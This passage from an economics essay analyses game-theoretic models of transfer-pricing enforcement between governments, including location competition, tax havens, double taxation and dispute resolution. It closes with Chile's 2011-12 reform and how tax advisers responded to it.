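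Ireland, long a low-tax country, expects to collect €5 billion from the 15 percent rate in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). That fits the models' prediction that a low-tax country can gain revenue from a minimum. But for American groups, the minimum now depends more heavily on whether the host country charges it. A low-tax country without a domestic top-up tax is more like the haven outside the minimum, and its neighbours still need transfer-pricing enforcement to keep profit from moving there.

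## Competing for a factory by tolerating profit shifting

In the models so far, firms move profit between countries but leave their factories where they are. If a firm can also choose where to build, lax control of transfer prices may attract its factory, so a government may have reason to refuse an agreement on strict control. Two of the models that Kato and Okoshi cite as examples of the prisoners' dilemma, by Peralta and her co-authors and by Hauck, don't fit it well.

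### Loose control as a hidden tax cut

Peralta and colleagues consider a firm that sells in two countries. It has a factory in one and a sales office in the other, which it supplies from the factory. Shipping is costly, so the firm earns more in the country with the factory. Suppose the factory earns 60, taxed at 30 percent, and the office earns 40, taxed at 10 percent. The table shows the firm's total tax bill.

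| | Plant in the high-tax country | Plant in the low-tax country |
|---|---|---|
| High-tax country is strict | 22 | 18 |
| High-tax country is loose | 10 | 10 |

Under strict control, the firm has to report its profit where it earned it, so it saves 4 in tax by building in the low-tax country. Under loose control, it reports all 100 in the low-tax country wherever the plant is. The high-tax country is then no longer at a disadvantage, and it gets the factory if the firm prefers it even slightly for some other reason.

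The high-tax country could achieve the same by cutting its tax rate to 10 percent, but Peralta and colleagues assume that one rate must apply to all firms, as the OECD and the European Union have recommended. Suppose the country's domestic firms earn 200. Under strict control it collects 60 from them and 12 from the sales office, 72 in all. If it cut the rate to 10 percent, it would collect only 26, even with the factory. If it keeps the 30 percent rate and stops checking transfer prices, it collects 60. Loose control therefore acts as a tax cut for one firm, and the country loses 12 in revenue instead of 46.

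Peralta and colleagues cite Cremer and Gahvari's finding that governments audit less when they can no longer compete through tax rates. This is a reason for caution about agreements that cover only rates.

The exact tie in the second row depends on the assumption that loose control lets the firm shift all its profit at no cost. If the firm could move only 80 percent of its profit out of the high-tax country, it would pay 0.8 more in tax by building there than in the other country. Loose control would still remove most of the high-tax country's disadvantage, but the firm would build there only if its preference for that country were worth at least 0.8.

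### How the two governments compete

A firm chooses between countries A and B, and picks B if its tax bill would be the same in both. Each government wants to maximize the sum of its tax revenue and its consumer surplus, which is the value customers place on what they buy minus the price they pay. The country with the factory has the larger consumer surplus because its customers don't pay for shipping. Control itself costs nothing in this model. As usual, the governments decide on control before they set their tax rates, and the firm then decides where to build.

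Only the control policy of the country with the higher tax rate matters, since no government objects to profit coming in. A government can try to undercut its neighbour's rate, or it can give up competing and tax its domestic firms as heavily as possible. Domestic profit can't escape tax in the model, so a government that gives up sets a rate of 100 percent. Peralta and colleagues report similar results when domestic profit does respond to tax, but the model's rates aren't forecasts.

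No pair of tax rates is stable. Each government wants to set its rate just below the other's until the rate is so low that one of them does better by giving up, and then the other can raise its rate again. In equilibrium, they choose their rates at random within a range. Each government's expected earnings depend on its floor, the lowest rate it would accept to undercut its neighbour. The government with the higher floor can expect only what it would earn by giving up, while the one with the lower floor can expect what it would earn by setting its rate at its neighbour's floor.

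### Why B may choose to be loose

Suppose domestic firms earn 100 in A and 150 in B, and that, because shipping costs are high, the plant earns 60 and the office only 15. If demand is linear, as Peralta and colleagues assume, consumer surplus in each market is half the firm's profit there, or 30 in the country with the plant and 7.5 in the other. The figures that follow are calculated from the model.

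If both countries are strict, A's floor is 58 percent and B's is 68 percent. B has more domestic revenue to lose by cutting its rate, so it gives up and A gets the factory. B then collects 150 from domestic firms and 15 from the sales office, and its consumer surplus of 7.5 brings the total to 172.5. If B is loose instead, the firm builds in B whatever the tax rates are. B loses the 15 from the sales office but gains 22.5 in consumer surplus, for a total of 180. Peralta and colleagues call this the location effect.

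High shipping costs make the factory more valuable to B's customers and the sales office less valuable to B's treasury. In this version of the model, B gains from loose rules only if the sales office would earn less than a third of what the factory earns. That requires shipping to cost at least 42 percent of the gap between the production cost and the highest price any customer would pay. With the 60/40 split in the first table, B would gain 10 in consumer surplus and lose 40 in revenue, so it would stay strict.

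A smaller B can have a different reason to be loose. If its domestic firms earn only 50, its floor is lower than A's and it gets the factory under either policy. But loose control makes A less willing to undercut. A would undercut a strict B to win the factory, but it can't win the factory from a loose B and would undercut only to attract the reported profit, which is worth less to A when shipping costs are high. A's floor therefore rises from 58 to 66 percent, which lets B charge more and raises B's payoff from 93.6 to 102.3. A earns 122.5 in both cases. Peralta and colleagues call this the aggressiveness effect. It makes B willing to be loose at somewhat lower shipping costs, as long as the office earns less than about 25.

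A has no such reason to be loose, because the firm chooses B whenever the tax bills are equal. Peralta and colleagues prove that A is always strict in equilibrium and that B is strict too when shipping is cheap. At most one country is therefore loose, so there is no race to the bottom in controls on profit shifting. There is also no race to the top, in which each authority claims too much profit. Other economists had found such a race in models where the firm can't move.

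B's lax enforcement attracts the factory only if the firm expects it to last. Once the factory is built, B would like to start enforcing its rules and tax the plant's profit of 60. The model rules this out by assuming that countries fix how strictly they control transfer prices before they set tax rates.

### Would both gain from strict control?

With domestic profits of 100 and 150, the four combinations give these payoffs, A's first.

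| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 138.6, 172.5 | 132.5, 180 |
| A loose | 131.3, 172.5 | 124.2, 180 |

This is not a prisoners' dilemma. A does better by being strict whatever B does, so only B is tempted to be loose. B also prefers joint looseness, which gives it 180, to joint strictness, which gives it 172.5. An agreement to be strict would help A at B's expense.

The same is true of any equilibrium in which only B is loose. Both countries would be strict if B tightened its own rules. B has chosen not to, so it can't gain from a treaty that makes it do so. When B is strict anyway, a treaty would change nothing.

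A payment from A to B may not help either. In the table, A would gain 6.1 from joint strictness and B would lose 7.5, so A couldn't afford to compensate B. If shipping costs were a little lower and the office earned 19, A would gain 5.8 and B would lose only 1.5, so a deal would be possible. In the case where B's domestic firms earn 50, A would have no reason to pay, because B's looseness costs it nothing.

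Peralta and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the firm's slight preference for B. If the firm chose at random when the tax bills were equal, A might also gain by being loose. But equal countries still wouldn't face a prisoners' dilemma, because a government that stays strict can secure what it would get if both were strict, whatever its neighbour does. If both being loose gives it less than that, it does better to stay strict when its neighbour is loose, so looseness isn't always its best choice. If both being loose gives more, the two governments don't want an agreement to be strict. With domestic profits of 100 in each country, a plant earning 60 and an office earning 15, each government gets 122.5 when both are strict. When only one is loose, it gets 124.9 and the other still gets 122.5.

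We can't say how often real governments behave this way. In the model, countries with a large domestic tax base are less likely to be lenient, and cheaper shipping leads to stricter control. Peralta and colleagues note that almost all small open economies were lenient when they wrote and that the United States had been a pioneer of strict rules. Both facts fit the model, but small countries may have been lenient because they had fewer auditors, and the paper doesn't test its predictions.

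### A high-tax country against a haven

In Hauck's model, all firms are in a high-tax country, so there is no factory to compete for. The firms differ in how much it costs them to shift profit to a haven that charges a flat fee. The high-tax country spends money to pressure firms that use the haven, for example through blacklists and bad publicity, and the haven spends money on lobbying to weaken that pressure.

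Hauck uses lobbying to explain why action against havens has achieved so little. The European Union's first blacklist, in December 2017, named 17 places. By late January 2018 the EU had removed eight, including Panama, after they promised at a high political level to fix the problems. EU tax decisions must also be unanimous, which helps any member that wants to protect a haven. Hauck cites a report that Britain opposed listing one of its overseas territories.

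An increase in effective pressure, the pressure that remains after lobbying, helps the high-tax country and hurts the haven. If the model's four cost and mobility parameters all equal 1, the high-tax country would earn 44.4 percent of total profit and the haven 11.1 percent with no pressure or lobbying. In equilibrium, after paying for pressure and lobbying, the high-tax country earns 55.3 percent and the haven 2.7 percent, and the share of firms using the haven falls from a third to 17 percent. These figures and those below are calculated from Hauck's formulas.

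The two governments do have something to agree on, because each spends money to offset the other's efforts. Suppose the haven stops lobbying and the high-tax country cuts its pressure by 6 percent, so that firms face the same effective pressure as before. The table shows each country's net revenue as a percentage of total profit, with the high-tax country's listed first.

| | Haven stops lobbying | Haven lobbies |
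|---|---|---|
| High-tax country cuts its pressure | 56.88, 2.89 | 55.29, 3.05 |
| High-tax country keeps its pressure | 57.04, 2.55 | 55.33, 2.72 |

Each government does better by breaking the truce, whatever the other does, but both prefer the truce to the fight. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so Kato and Okoshi's label is defensible here. But cooperation in this game avoids the cost of the fight without changing how strictly transfer prices are controlled.

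Stricter control is much harder to agree on. The haven would accept an increase in effective pressure of at most about 3 percent in return for no longer having to lobby. To maximize their combined net revenue, the two governments would loosen control, lowering effective pressure by 18 percent. The high-tax country would then earn 56.0 percent and the haven 4.0 percent, and both would be better off than in equilibrium. Other parameter values would give other percentages, but the haven always loses from effective pressure itself, and only the savings on lobbying or a payment could make it accept more pressure.

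The free-riding in Hauck's model is among havens. When a second haven joins, each lobbies less than a single haven would at the same level of pressure, because it benefits from the other's lobbying. Together, the two still lobby more than a single haven would.

### When tolerating profit shifting helps customers

Peralta and colleagues assume that strict control has no drawback except its effect on where the firm builds. Choi, Furusawa and Ishikawa (2020), in *Transfer pricing regulation and tax competition*, find that stricter control can also raise the price customers pay.

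The model has a firm with no competitors that sells only in its high-tax home country and buys a part from its subsidiary in a low-tax country. The home government caps the transfer price. Suppose the part costs €40 to make, each finished product needs one part and nothing else, and sales fall by one unit for every €1 increase in price, reaching zero at €140. The home country taxes profit at 30 percent and the other country at 10 percent. The table, calculated from the model, compares the strictest cap, which equals the part's €40 cost, with a cap of €83.75.

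| | Cap of €40 | Cap of €83.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | €90 | €83.75 |
| Units sold | 50 | 56.25 |
| Consumer surplus | €1,250 | €1,582 |
| Firm's profit after tax | €1,750 | €2,215 |
| Home tax revenue | €750 | €0 |
| Home welfare (sum of the three) | €3,750 | €3,797 |

Under the looser cap, each part the firm imports moves €43.75 of profit to the low-tax country and saves €8.75 in tax. The more the firm sells, the more parts it can import, so the tax saving works like a subsidy on each sale. The firm behaves as if the part cost €27.50. It lowers its price and sells some of the output that a firm without competitors would otherwise hold back. In a summary for general readers, Choi and colleagues call this an example of the theory of second best, which says that one distortion can partly offset another.

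At these tax rates, €83.75 is the best cap for the home country. A government that cared about its residents as a whole would therefore not want the strictest rule, even if enforcement were free and the other country cooperated fully. Hindriks and Nishimura's joint-welfare target leaves out this benefit to customers.

But home welfare rises by only about 1 percent, while the treasury loses all its revenue from the firm. If the government valued €1 of revenue at more than about €1.14 in private hands, perhaps because its other taxes harm the economy, the strictest cap would be best. The gain also depends on the owners living at home. If they were all foreigners, home would count only consumer surplus and tax revenue, which together fall from €2,000 to €1,582 under the looser cap, and no degree of tolerance would raise home welfare. Choi and colleagues also warn that when several firms compete,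 a multinational that inflates its transfer price gains at its rivals' expense and reduces the tax those rivals pay.

Their model also supports a tighter cap, provided the home country can raise its tax rate as well. At a rate of 50 percent, the firm saves more tax on each euro it shifts, so it can shift less per part and still have the same incentive to sell. The home country could then lower the cap to €75.71, customers would pay €75.71, and home welfare would rise to €4,133. Choi and colleagues prove that the best combination, in the limit, is a tax rate close to 100 percent and a cap close to cost. Customers benefit from the tax the firm saves on each extra sale, and a strict rule can preserve that saving if the tax gap is wide enough.

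Tax rates will not stay fixed if the other country can respond. In Choi and colleagues' model, the home country sets its rate first and the low-tax country follows. If the cap is tight, the home country sets a high rate and accepts some profit shifting, because its consumers gain and it loses little revenue. If the cap is loose, the home country does better by cutting its rate to zero, and the low-tax country then collects nothing.

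In the example, the change happens at a cap of about €59.70, assuming the firm could also buy the part from an outside supplier for €40. With a cap of €50, home welfare is €4,350 and the low-tax country collects €600. With a cap of €65, home welfare falls to €3,750 and the low-tax country collects nothing. The €50 results involve tax rates as high as 96 and 67 percent, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

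Choi and colleagues conclude that a haven doesn't always prefer lax rules and that two such countries could both support a common standard. This result is more hopeful than Hauck's, but it isn't a prisoners' dilemma either, since the home country would gain from a tight cap even if it acted alone. The two countries would still disagree about how tight to make the cap, because the home country wants it as close to €40 as possible, while the haven's revenue is highest just below €59.70.

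## Two tax authorities that both claim too much

So far, strict control has meant moving the transfer price closer to the arm's length price. A tax authority can also push the price past that point and claim profit that the firm earned in the other country. If both authorities do this, the firm pays tax twice on the same profit. An agreement then has to limit what the two governments claim instead of making their control stricter.

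Suppose a good costs €40 to make in one country and sells for €100 in another, and both countries tax profit at 25 percent. The exporting country insists on a transfer price of €80, while the importing country lets the affiliate deduct only €60.

| | Transfer price it accepts | Profit it taxes | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting country | €80 | €40 | €10 |
| Importing country | €60 | €40 | €10 |
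| Total | | €80 | €20 |

The firm should owe €15 on the €60 it earned, so it pays €5 too much. Changing its price won't help, because the importing country corrects a price of €80, the exporting country corrects a price of €60, and both correct any price in between. The two tax rates are the same, so the firm isn't trying to avoid tax.

Some evidence suggests that such conflicts are common. Diller, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people and ran an online survey, drawing on heads of tax at large German multinationals, transfer-pricing advisers and the German Federal Tax Office. The answers, which they describe as anecdotal, pointed to inconsistent standards between countries. One adviser called this "an issue for all tax authorities", inside and outside the OECD.

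### Why each government claims more

Mansori and Weichenrieder (2001), in *Tax Competition and Transfer Pricing Disputes*, begin with the United States, which had tightened its transfer-pricing rules out of concern that foreign companies were paying too little tax. They assume that each government uses these rules to collect as much tax as it can from multinationals. When the governments act separately, they tax some profit twice and international trade falls. Cooperation could raise both revenue and trade.

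Each government counts the revenue it gains from a higher claim but ignores the harm to its neighbour. The higher claim makes every sale less profitable, so the firm trades less and the other country's tax base shrinks too. Similarly, when two towns charge tolls on the same river, each sets its toll without considering the boats the other loses.

Extending the first example shows when this hurts the treasuries themselves. These calculations are not from Mansori and Weichenrieder's paper. Suppose sales of the good fall by one unit for every €1 increase in price, reaching zero at €160. If both countries accept a transfer price of €70, the firm charges customers €100 and sells 60 units, and each country collects €450. If the exporting country insists on €80 and the importing country on €60, the extra €5 of tax falls on every unit. The firm raises its price to about €103 and sells about 57 units.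 The exporting country then collects €567 and the importing country €614.

The firm and its customers lose from this dispute, but both treasuries gain. Two governments that cared only about revenue would have no reason to end it, so it is not a prisoners' dilemma.

Higher tax rates change the result. Suppose both countries tax profit at 50 percent, and each picks the transfer price that brings it the most revenue given the other's choice. The exporting country then insists on €100 and the importing country accepts only €40. The firm sells 30 units at €130 each. It earns €90 on each unit before tax, but the two countries together tax it as if it earned €150.

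Now suppose each country could moderate its claim by €10. The table shows revenue in euros, the exporting country's first.

| | Importing country accepts €50 | Importing country accepts €40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting country insists on €90 | 1,000, 1,400 | 875, 1,488 |
| Exporting country insists on €100 | 1,050, 1,313 | 900, 1,350 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma in which defecting means being stricter. Between these two claims, each country collects more by making the higher one, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint moderation to joint strictness. Joint moderation also raises sales from 30 units to 40 and lowers the price from €130 to €120. Mansori and Weichenrieder conclude that cooperation could raise revenue, but a shared gain alone doesn't show that strictness is always each government's best choice, which a prisoners' dilemma also requires.

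Trade falls in this example because each country fixes a transfer price per unit. If each country instead taxed a fixed share of the firm's actual profit, and the shares added up to more than 100%, the firm would still pay too much tax. But its best price would remain €100, as long as the tax left it some profit.

### Whether one common price would satisfy both

Even if both countries moderate their claims, the firm still pays tax on more than it earns. If they agreed on a single transfer price of €70 and kept their 50 percent rates, the firm would sell 60 units again and each country would collect €900. Compared with the dispute, the exporting country would gain nothing and the importing country would lose €450.

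The countries could solve this by changing their tax rates as well. With a rate of two thirds in both countries and a common transfer price of €64, the exporting country would collect €960 and the importing country €1,440. Both would have more revenue than in the dispute, and the firm would sell twice as many units.

A government that counts its consumers' gains has more reason to agree, even if tax rates stay at 50 percent. Ending the double taxation raises consumer surplus in the importing country from €450 to €1,800. Any common transfer price between €70 and €100 would then leave both countries better off.

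That range need not contain the arm's length price. If that price were €60, the exporting country would collect €600 under a common rule and €900 in the dispute, so it would refuse the rule. Raimondos-Møller and Scharf (2002), in *Transfer pricing rules and competing governments*, reach a similar conclusion in their own model. They find that governments acting separately tax multinationals too heavily, and derive conditions under which common rules would be a Pareto improvement. But common rules that follow the arm's length principle may not meet those conditions. The principle is meant to find the right price for a transaction, and that price may not divide the gain in a way both governments want.

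Common rules also change how firms and auditors behave. Diller, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) study this interaction and conclude that the effects of making two countries' transfer-pricing rules consistent "are not straightforward".

### Foreign owners and trade costs

Governments don't always want to be strict. Amerighi (2006), in *Transfer Pricing and Enforcement Policy in Oligopolistic Markets*, asks what makes two identical countries stricter or more lax. Each country is home to one multinational, which also sells in the other country through a subsidiary. The firms can't relocate, so neither government has a reason to attract them with lax enforcement. As usual, the governments choose enforcement before tax rates.

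Each government adds up consumer surplus, tax revenue and its residents' share of its own multinational's profit, then subtracts the cost of enforcement. Residents of a third country own the rest of each firm. If each country's residents own all of their multinational, neither government enforces the rules at all. They gain nothing from the higher tax rate that enforcement allows, because it takes money from their own residents and the two countries' taxes on each other's subsidiaries cancel out. As outsiders own more of the firms, they pay more of the tax, and both governments enforce the rules more strictly.

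Cheaper trade increases shipments between affiliates, which gives firms more opportunity to shift profit and makes high tax rates harder to keep. But it also makes the foreign-owned subsidiary in each country more profitable, and therefore a better source of revenue. The table shows enforcement effort calculated from Amerighi's formula, scaled so that effort equals 100 when outside ownership is 50 percent and trade is free. Trade costs are a percentage of the highest price any customer would pay.

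| Share of each firm that outsiders own | Trade cost 40% | Trade cost 20% | No trade cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 58 | 26 | 32 |
| 50% | 340 | 108 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,333 | 360 | 267 |

In the second row, falling trade costs first weaken enforcement and then strengthen it. When outsiders own everything, cheaper trade always weakens enforcement. In the model of Peralta and colleagues, by contrast, cheaper shipping leads to stricter control because a government gains less from attracting the factory.

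Amerighi calls the effect of outside ownership a "race to the top", but it isn't a race to claim too much. Enforcement in this model pushes the transfer price towards its true value and no further, so it never causes double taxation. In fact both governments still enforce too little for their own good. The tax rate they end up with is proportional to

2e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂),

which is Hindriks and Nishimura's formula for joint enforcement with ρ equal to 1. One country's effort therefore raises tax revenue in both. On the scale of the earlier payoff tables, each country gains 4 if both choose the effort that is best for the two together and 3 if both choose alone. A country that defects by itself gets 4.33 and leaves its neighbour with 1.33. This is the familiar prisoners' dilemma, in which defecting means being lax. The outside owners would lose if the two governments resolved it.

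The evidence on ownership is about tax rates. Amerighi cites Huizinga and Nicodème, who estimate that in Europe a 1 percent increase in foreign ownership raises the average corporate tax rate by between 0.5 and 1 percent. That fits the idea that governments tax more heavily when foreigners pay, but it doesn't show that they also hire more auditors.

### How treaties undo double taxation

Article 9 of the OECD's Model Tax Convention provides the main remedy in a tax treaty, the corresponding adjustment. Suppose the firm in the first example charged €60 and the exporting country raised the price to €80, collecting €5 more in tax. If the importing country agrees that €80 is the arm's length price, it reduces the affiliate's taxable profit by €20 and refunds €5. If it accepts only €70, it refunds €2.50, and the firm still pays €2.50 more in total than before the exporting country's adjustment.

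When the two tax authorities disagree, the firm can turn to the mutual agreement procedure. Treaties let taxpayers who may face double taxation ask the two countries' authorities to consult each other and remove it, as International Tax Review's *US outbound* explains. The officials who handle these cases, called competent authorities in the treaties, then negotiate over the price, and either can still veto a deal.

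This procedure makes overclaiming less profitable, because an authority may have to give back what it took. But if officials usually split the difference, an authority that expects to compromise still has a reason to start high. For example, if the exporting country claims €80 and the other country claims €60, they settle on €70. If the exporting country had claimed €90, it would have got €75.

Arbitration can weaken that incentive. Under the OECD's model treaty, a firm can demand arbitration of whatever the authorities haven't resolved after two years, although many treaties omit this clause. In one common form, each authority submits a figure and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. An exaggerated claim is then risky, because the arbitrators are more likely to pick the other side's figure. The possibility of arbitration may also lead officials to settle earlier.

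The OECD (2026) has revised its manual for officials and firms involved in these procedures. It describes 59 best practices, which authorities need not follow. According to RegFollower, the new edition adds practical guidance on arbitration, which the original did not cover. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the European Union's directive on tax disputes. Meijburg's *Insights from the Dutch MAP Annual Report 2025 and the EU Tax Omnibus Proposal* describes these changes as an effort to improve access to dispute resolution.

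A firm can instead try to prevent the dispute through a bilateral advance pricing arrangement (APA), usually covering several years, in which it and the two tax authorities agree on a pricing method before the transactions take place. At that point, neither authority knows exactly how much profit the method will give it, and neither has collected tax that it would have to refund.

### How often disputes end in agreement

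Governments resolved a record number of disputes through the mutual agreement procedure in 2025, and closed cases faster, according to the OECD's *Advance pricing arrangement statistics*. The table gives more detailed figures on transfer-pricing disputes in 2024, from BDO's *Transfer Pricing News* and the OECD (2025), and the OECD's count of advance pricing arrangements (APAs) in 2025. The total and the percentage of APAs closed are calculated from that count.

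| | Transfer-pricing disputes, 2024 | APAs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases started | 1,265 | 1,168 |
| Cases closed | 1,119 | 1,121 |
| Average time | 30.9 months to close | 40.2 months to grant |
| Successful outcome | 75.7% removed double taxation fully | 84% ended in an arrangement |

Another 12.5 percent of the transfer-pricing disputes ended in partial relief or relief under domestic law. Across disputes of all kinds, only 4 percent closed without agreement. Treaties let each country veto a settlement, but vetoes seem to block few cases outright, at least among those that firms bring.

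These figures are less useful for measuring how often double taxation happens, because they leave out firms that have no treaty to rely on and firms that accept a double charge when a case would cost more than it could recover. They also don't show which authority gave way. An authority that claimed €80 and settled at €70 appears in the same column as one that withdrew a baseless claim.

Delay is the more obvious weakness. The average transfer-pricing case takes about seven months longer than the OECD's 24-month target. EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025) reports that the US average rose from 28.5 months in 2023 to 39.6 in 2024. Agreeing in advance takes even longer, so some of the years an APA covers may have passed before it comes into force. The United States completed 110 APAs in 2025, down from 142 the year before, and EY's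 *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026) suggests that staff and budget cuts contributed to the fall.

New transfer-pricing disputes rose by 29 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees Boom in New Tax Dispute Resolution Cases Worldwide* (2025). This does not necessarily mean that authorities are claiming more. The OECD says the backlog was growing because the pandemic had temporarily reduced the number of price corrections that led to disputes, and this effect was fading.

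### The American and Mexican agreement on maquiladoras

Two tax authorities can also agree on a pricing method for a whole industry. A maquiladora is a factory in Mexico that assembles or processes goods for a foreign company, which usually owns the materials and much of the machinery. Mexico and the United States both have a claim on the profit, and it isn't obvious under the arm's length principle how much of it the factory earned.

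Mexican law offers a simple rule, known as a safe harbour. The factory reports taxable profit of at least 6.9 percent of the assets it uses or 6.5 percent of its costs, whichever is higher. A factory with $100 million of assets and $80 million of costs would report at least $6.9 million. Mexico and the United States agreed in 1999 on how to tax maquiladoras. Firms that wanted a different method could apply to the Mexican authority for an advance pricing agreement (APA), but an arrangement with Mexico alone didn't bind the United States.

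In October 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that it had agreed on a method with its Mexican counterpart, which then had about 700 applications from maquiladoras waiting. An American firm that accepted an arrangement with Mexico on the agreed terms would not face double taxation, so the two authorities didn't have to negotiate each case. Firms could still use the safe harbour or ask for a bilateral APA.

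The agreement greatly reduced the work involved, but it didn't stop either country from changing its domestic law. From 2022, Mexico no longer let maquiladoras use APAs for this purpose, leaving them with the safe harbour.

### Settling a case and tightening the rules

None of these procedures makes transfer-pricing rules stricter. When two authorities settle on €70, they decide how to divide one firm's profit, but not how much documentation other firms must keep, how many auditors to hire or what penalty to charge for a false price. Even the maquiladora agreement, which covered hundreds of factories, fixed a method of calculating profit but not the level of enforcement. In the additive model, two equal countries could resolve every dispute perfectly and still make only half the enforcement effort that would suit them both.

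Shared procedures are still a form of cooperation. Eden (1998), in *The International Tax Transfer Pricing Regime*, argues that tax authorities have built common principles, rules and procedures that help them regulate multinationals and reduce conflict over corporate tax. Governments can find such procedures easier to agree on than a costly increase in enforcement, because a settlement gives the firm relief without committing either treasury to spend more on future audits.

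The two kinds of agreement may still depend on each other. A government that hires more auditors to stop profit shifting could also use them to claim profit that belongs to its neighbour. Before a country agrees to tighter rules, it therefore has good reason to want a reliable way to challenge the other country's corrections, and perhaps binding arbitration.

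## Chile's unilateral reform and the behaviour of tax authorities

The models assume that profit shifting costs firms more when a government spends more on enforcement. Chile provides a test of this because it tightened its transfer-pricing rules sharply in 2011 and 2012 without any other country agreeing to do the same. In *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2022) used tax and customs records and found no sign that multinationals shifted less profit or paid more tax, though the evidence is stronger on profit shifting than on tax paid.

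### What Chile changed

Chile's corporate tax rate was only 17 percent in 2010 and 22.5 percent in 2015, but many countries had lower rates, so multinationals still had a reason to move profits out of the country. About 5,500 of Chile's 300,000 companies are multinationals, and they pay more than 60 percent of its corporate tax.

In 2011, while Congress debated a new law, the tax authority set up a specialist transfer-pricing unit. International Tax Review's *Chilean tax authority increases transfer pricing audits* dates the law to 27 September 2012. The law requires firms to report all their transactions with foreign affiliates and explain how they set the prices. Firms filed the first reports in 2013. The law also shifted the burden of proof from the tax authority to firms, which must now justify their prices.

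Chile's tax authority doubled its number of transfer-pricing experts and tripled its spending on their pay. It carried out 7 transfer-pricing audits in 2010 and an average of 54 a year from 2012 to 2015. Mescall and Klassen (2018) rated about 30 countries by how risky it was for a firm to misprice its internal sales, and Chile rose from second-to-last place in 2010 to fourth in 2012. They predicted these ratings from each country's rules and enforcement, so Chile's rise reflects how strict its new system looked and doesn't show whether it worked.

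### Payments abroad and tax paid

Bustos and colleagues first compared what a multinational in Chile paid its affiliates in a given country with what it paid unrelated companies there, since only payments to affiliates can cut the group's tax bill. Before the reform, multinationals paid affiliates about 4.9 percent more, relative to unrelated companies, when the affiliates' country had a tax rate one percentage point lower.

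If the reform had worked, that figure should have shrunk, but it grew to 6.2 percent, although the increase could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence range extends down to 4.2 percent, so the reform could have reduced firms' sensitivity to foreign tax rates by about a seventh at most. The result was similar for royalties, services and interest. For goods, the customs records don't show whether the foreign partner is an affiliate, so the researchers matched them with firms' new tax reports to find trade that probably took place within a group. They found no reduction in that trade either.

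Apart from goods, these records cover only money leaving Chile, so they would not show whether a firm undercharged its affiliates for services. Tax payments should reflect that kind of shifting too. Bustos and colleagues therefore compared multinationals with Chilean companies that trade or make payments abroad but have no foreign affiliates. The multinationals are much larger, so the researchers divided each firm's tax by its payroll and adjusted for industry and sales. The two groups' domestic sales moved in parallel before and after the reform, which makes the comparison more believable. The change in multinationals' tax payments ranged from −0.18 to +0.58 percent, depending on the final year included.

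### How much of the revenue gap the reform closed

Hindriks and Nishimura use the Chilean result to argue that countries should enforce transfer-pricing rules together. In their 2025 paper, they write that the reform closed at best 2.35 percent of the revenue gap, compared with an estimated loss of about 20 percent.

The 2.35 percent comes from the June 2022 version of the Chilean study. Bustos and colleagues' highest estimate there was a 0.47 percent increase in tax payments, which is 2.35 percent of the 20 percent figure they took from separate work by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman on how much revenue countries lose to profit shifting.

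In the 2022 version, Bustos and colleagues describe the 20 percent as a share of corporate tax revenue. From 2023, they describe it as a share of the corporate tax that multinationals pay, and in their January 2026 revision they also put the loss at 12 percent of all corporate tax revenue. The two figures are consistent because multinationals pay roughly 60 percent of the total. The 0.47 percent also refers to multinationals' tax, so the right comparison is with the 20 percent, not the 12 percent.

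The comparison is rough. A few very large firms account for much of the revenue behind the 20 percent figure, while the estimate of the reform's effect weights small and large multinationals equally. The 20 percent figure is also for 2015, so it measures what Chile was still losing after the reform.

The phrase "at best" is a more serious problem, because the 2.35 percent comes from the highest of several central estimates, each with a wide margin of error. Except in the first row, the shares of the gap below are calculated from results in slides by Bustos and colleagues.

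| | Change in multinationals' tax | Share of the 20 percent gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, 2022 version | +0.47% | 2.35% |
| Highest later estimate | +0.58% | 2.9% |
| Highest estimate, counting extra tax paid after audits | +1.5% | 7.5% |
| Top of the 95 percent range, data to 2015 | +11.6% | 58% |
| Bottom of the 95 percent range, data to 2015 | −10.4% | −52% |

The tax data alone are consistent with the reform closing more than half of the gap or widening it by 50%. The case that the reform failed therefore depends mainly on the data on payments to affiliates, where the range of plausible effects is much narrower.

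Even if Chile's reform did fail, that doesn't show that a joint reform would have succeeded. No other country tightened its rules together with Chile, so there is no joint reform to compare it with. The explanation that Bustos and colleagues favour would also apply to many joint reforms.

### How tax advisers responded

Between 2010 and 2014, the number of transfer-pricing consultants at Chile's four largest accounting firms rose from 8 to 95, according to the heads of their transfer-pricing departments. Online career profiles show a rise from 9 to 67. The number of other tax consultants didn't rise in the same way.

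Bustos and colleagues interviewed consultants, company tax staff and officials to find out why. Most multinationals first hired consultants to help with the new reports. To prepare a report, a firm had to put its internal transactions in order, and a consultant who had seen them all could then suggest cheaper ways to arrange them. One former consultant described telling clients every year how much money they were losing, until "sooner or later" they changed their prices.

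A common suggestion was to provide services such as marketing or personnel management from fewer countries. The tax records fit this account, since the number of countries where multinationals paid affiliates fell by 36 percent, and none of the fall involved tax havens. But firms may also centralise services to cut costs unrelated to tax. Chilean tax filings don't show which firms used consultants, so the researchers couldn't check whether those firms shifted more profit than others.

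They set out the argument in a model where

profit shifted = tax gap × advisers' skill / strictness of enforcement.

If a government doubles the strictness of enforcement and the firm responds by hiring advisers who are twice as good at avoiding detection, the firm shifts as much profit as before. Hindriks and Nishimura's joint enforcement level, E, then corresponds to strictness divided by the advisers' skill, and a government controls only the strictness.

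In this model, how a government enforces its rules also matters. More paperwork leads firms to hire consultants, who can do it more cheaply than the firms' own staff. Higher penalties make tax planning less profitable, so fewer firms pay for it. Two governments that agreed on an enforcement budget could therefore get very different results depending on how they spent it.

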